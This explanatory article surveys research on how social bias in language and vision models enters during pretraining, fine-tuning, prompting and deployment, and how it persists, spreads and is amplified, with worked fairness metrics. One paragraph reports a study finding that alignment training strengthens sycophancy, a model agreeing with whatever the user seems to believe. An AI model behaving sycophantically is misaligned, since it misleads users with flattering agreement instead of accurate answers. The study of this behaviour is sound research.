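# How bias in trained models persists and spreads through the systems that use them

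## What bias in a trained model is and how it is measured

A trained model is biased when it systematically treats or describes groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. For example, a translation program is biased if, when translating from a language without gendered pronouns, it uses "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse in otherwise identical sentences. A screening tool is biased if it scores equally able job applicants lower when their names suggest a particular ethnic origin. Researchers have studied gender most, partly because pronouns and first names make it easy to label in text, but the same methods apply to race, age, dialect and other traits.

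The first widely noticed measurements of bias in language software date from 2016 and 2017. Programs of that period represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding, computed from the words that tended to appear near it. Words with similar uses got similar numbers, and simple arithmetic on the numbers could complete analogies. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They also proposed a way to subtract the gender component, but later researchers disputed whether it worked. A year later, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that embeddings reproduced associations psychologists had measured in people, such as a closer tie to pleasant words for European American names than for African American names. Current models compute a word's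 numbers from its context, so these specific results don't carry over to them, but it remains true that a program that learns only which words occur together also learns social associations.

### How developers build a system, and where bias enters

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a survey of thirty types of bias, divides the life of a generative AI system into stages, from data collection through training to deployment and maintenance. Bias can enter at any stage.

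Pretraining is the largest stage of training. Developers gather internet-scale text, and often images and audio, and train a network to predict what comes next. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not yet reliably answer questions. Skewed associations enter at this stage because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Those frequencies can differ from the ones in the world because writers choose what to mention.

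A model also makes more mistakes on groups with few examples in its training data. Overall accuracy can hide this. If 95% of test cases come from a group on which the model is 98% accurate, and 5% from a group on which it is 70% accurate, overall accuracy is still 96.6%.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests and good answers. In alignment training, they teach it to behave as they want, which includes not voicing prejudice. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the assistant's answers and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' tastes and blind spots enter the training through their ratings. Maghool and Ceravolo class such judgements as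 human subjectivity, which they list as a source of bias alongside societal prejudice and technical limitations.

A company that wants the assistant for a particular job can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or write a prompt, which steers the output without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning data often carry labels that record past human decisions, such as whom a firm promoted or which borrowers a bank accepted. A model that perfectly predicts whom managers promoted has learned their habits as well as whatever they knew about good work.

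The last stage is the model's use inside a larger process. A recruiter might set a cut-off score, read only the top twenty names, or overrule the ranking when it looks odd. These choices can create, enlarge or cancel a difference between groups without any change to the model.

People often confuse persistence, propagation and amplification. Persistence means that a bias survives a later step meant to change or replace the model, as when an association between nurses and women remains after fine-tuning on a balanced set of résumés. Propagation means that a bias passes from one model to another model, a person or a decision, as when a recruiter adopts a model's skewed ranking. Amplification means that the bias in the output is larger than the bias in the input. A bias can persist for years or spread to thousands of decisions without growing.

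### Why a model can exaggerate its data

Ordinary training for accuracy can amplify an imbalance in the data. Suppose that 70% of the nurses in a dataset are women, and a model must predict a nurse's gender from occupation alone. The most accurate strategy is to output "woman" every time, which is right in 70% of cases but turns a 70% majority in the data into 100% of the output. Outputting "woman" at random 70% of the time would match the proportions in the data, but it would be right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

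Weak evidence may not change the model's answer. If the input also contains a clue that appears twice as often with male nurses as with female ones, the odds of woman to man shift from 70:30 to 70:60, so the answer is still "woman". Only a clue more than 2.3 times as common among the men (70 divided by 30) would change it.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a version of the same problem, using pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with two nurses for every doctor. A classifier that always picks the most likely label labels all of them nurses. A model that samples its labels at random, in proportion to the learned probabilities, labels two thirds of them nurses. Sampling keeps the original ratio, so it doesn't reduce the imbalance in the data, and it is less accurate than picking the most likely label.

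Chatbots usually sample, though often from sharpened probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the sharpening. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the nurse in the example is a woman 70% of the time. At T = 0.5, the figure is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, and it approaches 100% as T falls towards zero. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in how much they exaggerate the same learned association.

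The early demonstration of amplification on real data came from image labelling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, took two collections of photographs. One, imSitu, has labels for the activity in a picture and for who or what plays each role in it; they kept 212 activities that people perform. The other, MS-COCO, has labels for objects, and they inferred the gender of the people shown from the captions. For each activity they computed a bias score, the share of its images that show a woman (or a man) among all those that show either:

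b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

where c is a count of images. They computed the score once on the training images and again on the model's labels for new images, and took the difference as the amplification. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 0.17. "Serving" went from 40% male to 12% male. "Tuning", already 88% male, became entirely male.

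These cases are more striking than the average, which was an amplification of 0.050 across all activities and 0.036 across all objects. Amplification occurred in 46% of activities and about two thirds of objects. It tended to be larger where the training data was more imbalanced. Where one gender made up more than 70% of the training cases, mean amplification was 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects.

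Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the amplification by constraining the predictions so that the gender ratio for each activity or object stayed within 0.05 of the ratio in the training data. On the test images, this reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But because the target was the training ratio, even a perfect correction would have left two women cooking for every man. Their models were also from an earlier generation. The activity model scored only about 24% on the standard accuracy measure, and a model that is so often unsure has to rely heavily on what is most common in its training data. A more accurate model has less need to, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current systems, although the mechanism is the same.

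### Three ways to measure bias

The simplest measure uses only outcomes. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom a process selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 60 of 200 male applicants and 33 of 150 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the women's impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73.

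The usual threshold in US employment practice is 0.8. Under guidelines that date from 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. For example, if four of ten men and three of ten women are selected, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

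According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, would still allow claims over unequal impact.

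Unlike an impact ratio, the equal-opportunity gap takes account of who was qualified. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed it in 2016. It compares groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people in a category whom the model correctly places in it. If a model recognises 90 of 100 male surgeons as surgeons and 75 of 100 female surgeons, the gap is 15 percentage points.

A common testing ground for this measure is Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. It contains a large number of short biographies of people in 28 occupations, each with a label for occupation and gender, and the task is to predict the occupation from the text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, give the gap for an occupation c as

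EO(c) = TPR(c, men) − TPR(c, women)

where TPR is the true positive rate. To get one figure for the whole model they square the gap for each occupation and average the squares. The squaring matters, because a gap of +20 points for professors and one of −20 for nurses would otherwise average to zero.

Both of these measures test the model on a task. Researchers call bias measured this way extrinsic, and bias measured in the model itself intrinsic. The associations in word embeddings were an intrinsic measure. A more recent one uses CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in only a few words. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more probable, so 50% would mean no overall preference.

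WinoBias, published in 2018 by the same five researchers who ran the image-labelling study, is an extrinsic counterpart. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and contains a pronoun, and the software must work out whom the pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The nurse phoned the engineer and asked her to repair the lift", the grammar makes clear that "her" refers to the engineer. If a program gets 95 of 100 such sentences right when the pronoun fits the stereotype and 80 of 100 when it does not, it has a gap of 15 points on a task that real software has to perform.

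### Why two measures can disagree

Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants and has recorded 60 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. If a model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it selects 48 men and 24 women. The equal-opportunity gap is zero, but the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the threshold. Both figures are correct. To equalise the selection rates, the employer would have to select people it has recorded as unqualified or turn away more of the qualified men.

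But the records may be wrong. Suppose that 60 of the women were able to do the job, and past managers overlooked half of them. Measured against true ability, the model has selected 24 of 60 capable women, or 40%, and 48 of 60 capable men, or 80%. The gap is now 40 points instead of zero, although the model is the same. An equal-opportunity gap is therefore only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. When those labels record past decisions, a model that repeats the bias in those decisions can show no gap.

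The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If an employer accepts everyone above the higher group's midpoint, it accepts 50% of that group and 42% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.84. If it raises the cut-off to accept only the top 2.5% of the higher group, it accepts about 1.5% of the lower group, and the ratio drops to roughly 0.6. A small difference inside a model can therefore go unnoticed in one use and become a large difference in another, which is one reason an intrinsic score is a poor guide to extrinsic bias.

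Proskurina and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on text it had generated, and measured its bias after each round. In one series of five rounds, the combined equal-opportunity gap on Bias in Bios rose from 13.18 to 19.38, which indicates more bias, while the share of CrowS-Pairs on which the model favoured the stereotype fell from 57.81% to 55.63%, which indicates slightly less. Part of the explanation may be that the CrowS-Pairs score counts how often the model favours the stereotyped sentence but ignores by how much. The likelihood gap on the same pairs widened from 2.932 to 4.049. The model is small and neither series moved steadily, so some of the divergence may be chance, but it still makes a single bias score for a model hard to trust.

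Choosing a measure also means deciding which differences need justification, which is partly a value judgement. Few people object when a medical model predicts a higher risk of breast cancer for women than for men. Many more disagree about whether an insurer may charge young drivers extra because, as a group, they have more accidents. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has no meaning apart from a goal or reference point, and that it depends on what a system is supposed to optimise, whom it serves and which values come first. US employment law has a procedure for disputes over whether a difference is justified. Once a plaintiff shows that a selection method has an unequal impact, the employer must prove that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

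Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about where bias persists and what to do about it. Some think systems inherit it from the pretrained model. Others think it comes mainly from how people adapt and use the model. A third group thinks it comes mainly from the feedback between a model's outputs and the data that later models learn from. A fourth thinks bias need not persist anywhere for long, because developers can correct a model more easily than anyone can correct a person.

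## The view that bias is inherited from pretraining

Most companies that want a chatbot, a search tool or a résumé screener adapt somebody else's base model by fine-tuning or prompting, rather than training their own from scratch. People who trace bias to pretraining argue that if thousands of products share a handful of base models, and adaptation changes those models only a little, then the products share the models' biases too, and those biases should be removed from the base model. The premise that adaptation changes little is contested. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) supports it, stating that social biases "survive the very fine-tuning meant to remove them".

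Researchers call the testable part of this view the bias transfer hypothesis. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the hypothesis that social biases a model absorbs in pretraining also appear as harmful behaviour in the tasks people later adapt it to. Ryan Steed and colleagues coined the name in 2022, but their own results went against the hypothesis, as did those of most studies from that period. Those studies fine-tuned fairly small models that fill in blanks in a sentence, whereas most of the evidence for inheritance comes from other models and other kinds of adaptation.

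### Why a bias could survive adaptation

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a very simple model to show what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. After each example, training changes the weights w in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) x

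where y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the error. The change is therefore always a multiple of the input itself, and a feature that is zero in an example gets no correction from it.

Suppose a face classifier learned in pretraining to treat a beard as a sign of age, and a company fine-tunes it only on pictures of women. The beard feature is zero in every new picture, so its weight doesn't change. The model will still link beards to age when it classifies a man, even though the company's data contain no such link. The same is true of any combination of features that never varies in the new data, and a small dataset has many such combinations.

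Fine-tuning a network with many layers can change its features as well as the weights on them, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on real image classifiers. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on the result. Then they adapted the model to other tasks whose pictures contained no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused errors, and it caused more errors when they had retrained only the last layer than when they had retrained all of them.

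They also tried to cancel the bias by scattering squares at random through the new training data, so that a square no longer predicted anything. Retraining only the last layer on these data did not fully remove the model's reliance on the square, but retraining every layer did.

Biases that nobody had planted also persisted after fine-tuning. ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with no tennis ball class, and pasting a yellow circle into the images still shifted its answers. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react this way. They also pretrained a model on celebrity portraits in which old men and young women were over-represented, then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old and half young. It still tended to call men old. When they retrained only the last layer, the association persisted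 even if the fine-tuning data had equal numbers of old and young people of both sexes.

A bias is therefore most likely to persist when the new data contain nothing relevant to it or when adaptation changes the model only slightly. Prompting is the extreme case, since it changes no parameters.

The reinforcement learning that helps turn a base model into an assistant can also preserve what came before. Besides rewarding answers that score highly with the model of people's ratings, called the reward model, developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, because otherwise it may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this procedure. The probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

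π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base is the starting model's probability, r is the reward model's score, β sets how much the score counts relative to the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

The formula includes the starting model's probabilities as a factor. If that model continues "The engineer said that" with "he" nine times as often as with "she", and the reward model scores both equally, the assistant keeps the nine-to-one ratio. To make the two equally likely, the reward model would have to score "she" higher by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 when β is 1. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows why a bias that raters do not notice can survive alignment training unchanged.

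### How early stereotypes appear

If stereotypes came mainly from post-training, base models should show few of them. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026) tested this by measuring bias in more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They used CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet, with pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

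In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps (about 7% of pretraining), as the model was learning to predict ordinary text. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the training text. That correlation was absent at the start and significant from step 2,000 onwards. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, which would make them hard to avoid in any model trained on ordinary text.

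Even if the score stays level, post-training could have replaced one source of the stereotype inside the model with another. To test for this, Yahia and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the group word ("Italy" in the example), which disrupted its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) one position at a time to see which positions restored the preference. These positions were much the same before and after post-training in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model also restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own.

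For stereotypes about professions, the strength of the preference rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it fell slightly in all three models.

This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves stereotyped associations in place, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest in the study. It is weaker evidence about what users see. Both tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made sentences, and a model can assign a high probability to a stereotype without stating it in answer to a question. Yahia and colleagues wanted to use a question-answering test as well, but the early versions of the models often couldn't produce a valid answer.

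### Swapping the data and keeping the model

A more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning is to fine-tune different base models on the same data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as naming a higher figure after hearing a high number. All but a few of these biases have nothing to do with social groups, so the experiment is evidence about how a learned tendency carries over from one stage of training to the next, and only indirect evidence about discrimination.

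Researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. They measured 32 bias scores for each trained model, then tested whether the scores were more alike among models that shared a base model or among those that shared instruction data.

The main measure was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlapped substantially. The two base models also differ in architecture, so the pretraining data may not account for the whole effect.

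Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. This could help biases from pretraining persist, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

The base models showed little bias on some of these tests. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before its original fine-tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models were still biased in the direction associated with their base model. They conclude that pretraining creates a latent tendency toward bias, which fine-tuning brings out.

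*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports something similar for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Base models almost never followed cues about the user's beliefs, but they contained a faint internal trace of the tendency, which alignment training made three to five times as strong. If a bias has little visible effect until fine-tuning amplifies it, pretraining is only part of its origin, and developers could also prevent the harm during fine-tuning.

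Christian and colleagues applied the same logic to reward models, where inherited bias is worrying because developers use these models to correct others. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The researchers took ten leading reward models, all built on either Llama or Gemma, and had them score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was moderate. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same split before developers turned them into reward models.

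Different developers had built the ten models, so differences in training data might have explained the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a larger dataset, it mostly closed at around 100,000 pairs.

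More training data did not always eliminate the differences. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's preferences too.

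These preferences were about values rather than groups of people, and single words are a narrow test. But the result matters for the formula above because, if the reward model and the assistant come from the same base model, the reward model's corrections may be biased in the same direction as the assistant.

### What prompting leaves in place

The most widely cited numbers for social bias in this debate come from Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, who used the pronoun test WinoBias to compare bias before and after prompting. To measure bias before prompting, they gave the model a sentence followed by "The pronoun 'she' refers to" and looked at how it continued. To measure it after prompting, they asked the same question as multiple choice, with "Unknown" as a third option. Zero-shot prompts contained only the question, and few-shot prompts also contained worked examples, usually three.

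For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when the pronoun was female. They then correlated the differences before prompting with the differences after it. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. The aggregate bias in the table is the average size of the 40 differences, ignoring their direction.

| Model | Aggregate bias before prompting | Aggregate bias with a few-shot prompt | Correlation |
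|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 25.72% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 11.18% | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 27.07% | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 29.15% | 0.98 |

A correlation measures whether the pattern of bias is the same and ignores its size. If a model leans towards men by 60 points for carpenters and towards women by 40 points for nurses, and a prompt cuts these to 30 and 20, the bias has halved but the correlation is still perfect. Something close to this happened in Llama 3 70B, where aggregate bias fell from about 22% to about 10% with a zero-shot prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. In Falcon 40B the bias hardly changed. The paper gives Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B identical zero-shot results in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the size of the zero-shot change in those two models is uncertain.

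The persistence of the pattern still matters, because a system with half the bias in the same directions makes fewer errors, but those errors affect the same people. However, the correlations cannot support the claim that prompting has no effect on bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and their design would not support a strong one. Both measurements test the same model on the same sentences with nearly the same question, so a high correlation is partly to be expected from any stable model. It would be more surprising if the pattern in WinoBias predicted whom the model favoured in a different task, such as ranking job applicants.

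The four models in the table had also already been instruction-tuned, so the first measurement was not of pretraining alone. The team therefore repeated the test on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. Bias before and after prompting again correlated at 0.96 or more, and the pattern of bias in each base model correlated at 0.98 or more with the pattern in its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning reduced the aggregate bias from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon.

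For traits other than gender, the team used a question-answering test, and the results varied more. The lowest correlation for each trait was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The age figure compares only two groups, old and not old, so a high correlation mostly means that their order stayed the same.

Instructions to be fair had a small effect on bias. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the Apple work, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B few-shot prompts that asked for answers promoting gender equality, and others that asked for misogynistic answers. Aggregate bias was 26% with a neutral prompt, 23% with the equality prompts and 31% with the misogynistic ones. Across all the models and prompts, the correlation with the original pattern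 of bias was at least 0.92.

Stronger prompts did change the inherited pattern in some models, but none of the methods did so reliably across models. In the later paper, a method that first replaces revealing words with neutral placeholders cut Llama 3 8B's aggregate bias to under 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but left the correlation above 0.85 in the other three models. The team also tried starting the prompt with the reverse of each stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In Llama 3 70B, this replaced the original bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. The correlation became −0.80, and the aggregate bias was 29%, about three times its level with an ordinary prompt.

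Bias has an even more direct path to the output in models that connect text and images. CLIP and BLIP-2 represent pictures and sentences as points in a shared space, so a program can search for the sentences closest to a picture without further training. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) measured whether each photograph of a face lay closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. Photographs of Black women were closest to the unpleasant words, and those of Asian women were closest to the pleasant ones. The team then had the model retrieve 500 short sentences for each photograph and calculated their average pleasantness. They also ran similar comparisons from text to images. Across 114 analyses, the correlation between bias in the shared space and bias in the retrieved results averaged 0.83.

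As a baseline for that figure, Ghate and colleagues tested how well the pleasantness of ordinary images and words carried over into retrieval, and found a correlation of 0.86. Associations with social groups therefore carried over about as well as other information did. This is unsurprising, because retrieval uses the same distances as the measure of bias. The team calculated each correlation within a single group, such as photographs of Black women, so the correlations do not show how large the gap between groups is after retrieval. They acknowledge that the design does not fully establish causality. The study is most useful as a limiting case, because the model is not adapted to the task and there is little to prevent its existing bias from affecting the results.

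### Whether the base model is the right place to intervene

Several of these teams conclude that bias is best addressed in the pretrained model. Yahia and colleagues write that removing bias effectively requires intervening during pretraining, and Sivakumar and colleagues call fairer pretrained models the most direct solution. The argument is partly economic, since one correction to a base model would benefit every product built on it, including those of small companies with neither the staff nor the access to correct it themselves.

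Some early evidence supports this view. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reduced bias in a language model and then fine-tuned it for tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, that work found that reducing bias before fine-tuning can make the model fairer on the later tasks.

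However, post-training that targets a bias may remove it even when ordinary post-training does not. Salman and colleagues removed their planted bias by retraining every layer on data that contradicted it. The Apple team reduced bias in a finished Mistral 7B without retraining. They found the 10 of its 1,024 attention heads (components that relate words in a sentence to one another) that responded most unequally to gender, and replaced their output with an average value. Aggregate bias fell from 34% to 27%, and accuracy rose.

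It is also unclear how to make pretraining fairer. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data and found broadly similar biases in all of them. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores up on one and down on the other. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 with another. The developers of these datasets were not trying to reduce bias, so a deliberate attempt might do better, though it would still have to avoid removing associations that some tasks need.

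Most companies cannot change how a base model is trained, but they can choose which one to use. In the Apple study, Llama 3 70B was less biased before any prompting than the other three models were with their best ordinary prompts.

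## The view that bias is made in adaptation and use

A less biased base model does not guarantee a less biased product. Whoever adapts the model chooses the task, the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the cut-off score, and any of these choices can create a difference between groups that the base model did not have. People who trace bias to these choices argue that nobody can certify a base model as fair, because the harm an association does depends on how the model is used. An association between nurses and women may do no harm in a program that summarises hospital reports, but it can keep men from getting jobs in one that ranks applicants for nursing posts. On this view, the companies that adapt and deploy models should do most of the work of preventing bias.

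### Why no base model can be fair for every use

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the general argument about large language models (LLMs), starting with the simplest idea of fairness, withholding sensitive information. A bank that trains a lending model on a table of customer data can delete the gender column, although other columns may still reveal gender. Text has no such column, and in a story where Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting Portugal removes the reason. LLMs can also often guess a writer's age, location and gender from text that mentions none of them.

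Different uses also need different corrections. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant, and someone drafting an email about harassment at work may need the model to understand who is a man and who is a woman. Removing gender from the model for the lender makes it worse for the other two. Removing every trait that is sensitive in some use would leave the model with little information for any use.

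Even for a single use, the result depends on the population. Suppose a screening tool selects everyone with at least five years' experience. In a city where 40% of both male and female applicants have that much, the impact ratio is 1. In a city where 50% of the men and 30% of the women do, the same tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Tosca Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population someone might apply it to.

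Models that are fair individually can also produce an unfair process when combined. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen résumés and another to score video interviews, and each passes half of the men and half of the women. If both models pass the same men, but their results for the women are unrelated, half of the men pass both stages and only a quarter of the women do. The hiring process then has an impact ratio of 0.5, although each model has a ratio of 1.

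These arguments rule out a guarantee of fairness in every setting, which is a very demanding standard, but they don't show that all base models are equally bad or that improving one is pointless. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that it is an open question how far a model can partly satisfy several fairness measures at once. They also leave model developers with duties, such as sharing information about how people use their systems, because deployers can't test for problems they can't see. But they doubt that pronoun puzzles like those in WinoBias can provide satisfactory evidence for or against a model's fairness. This challenges the inheritance view, since its most widely cited numbers come from WinoBias.

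### Tracing a classifier's errors to its fine-tuning data

If products inherit their bias from pretraining, changing the bias of the pretrained model should change the bias of the product. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* using RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks in text. They fine-tuned it separately to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed, and to judge whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people away. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups, for example with the word "gay".

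Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the model in several ways. They replaced all its parameters with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pretraining. They added random noise to its word embeddings. They also used an algorithm to subtract the gender component from its representations, at up to 50 times the standard strength.

None of this made much difference on the biographies. A model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across the 28 occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. The classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one, however strongly the researchers applied the subtraction.

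On the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink. This result is harder to interpret than the one on the biographies, because skipping pretraining lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4% on the toxicity task but only from 86.3% to 80.4% on the biographies.

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to compare the two possible sources. For the biographies, it had the form

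log(TPR_she / TPR_he) = β₀ + β₁ · (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ · (share of women in the fine-tuning data) + controls

where TPR_she and TPR_he are the true positive rates for biographies of women and men in an occupation. The measure of bias before fine-tuning was how strongly the model preferred "she" to "he" in sentences such as "she works as a surgeon". A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing the model's original preference by about as much as the subtraction had done for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. For toxicity, a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group went with 6.3% more false alarms, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in the model's original negativity about the group.

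A variable that predicts the bias in a regression may not cause it. When the researchers removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the bias hardly changed, and its pattern across occupations correlated at 0.94 with the original. The share of women therefore seems to stand in for something else in the data, probably the different ways in which people describe men's and women's careers.

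Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found support for that explanation in a near-repeat of the study with BERT, an older model of the same kind. Balancing the pronouns again failed. They then looked for the words that carried the bias by searching BERT's embeddings for those closest to "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The pretrained model showed less bias for every occupation after fine-tuning on the edited text.

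Pretraining did matter in one experiment by Steed and colleagues. They removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data. A model without pretraining then lost its original pattern of bias, because the data no longer contained anything to learn it from. The pretrained model kept almost all of its own, with a correlation of 0.93, and still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suggest it had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

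Pretraining and the fine-tuning data were thus each enough to produce the bias on the toxicity task. When two sources can each produce the same effect, removing only one changes little, so an experiment that does this will make that source look unimportant. The finding that a cleaner base model did not help is therefore consistent with pretraining being a real source of bias. A company that cleans up only the base model or only the fine-tuning data may see no improvement.

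### Choosing data to overwrite an inherited bias

A company that knows which bias its model has inherited can choose fine-tuning data to counteract it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how much this takes, using a standard image classifier and photographs of celebrities. They first measured how often an inherited bias survives fine-tuning. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images to recognise 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes.

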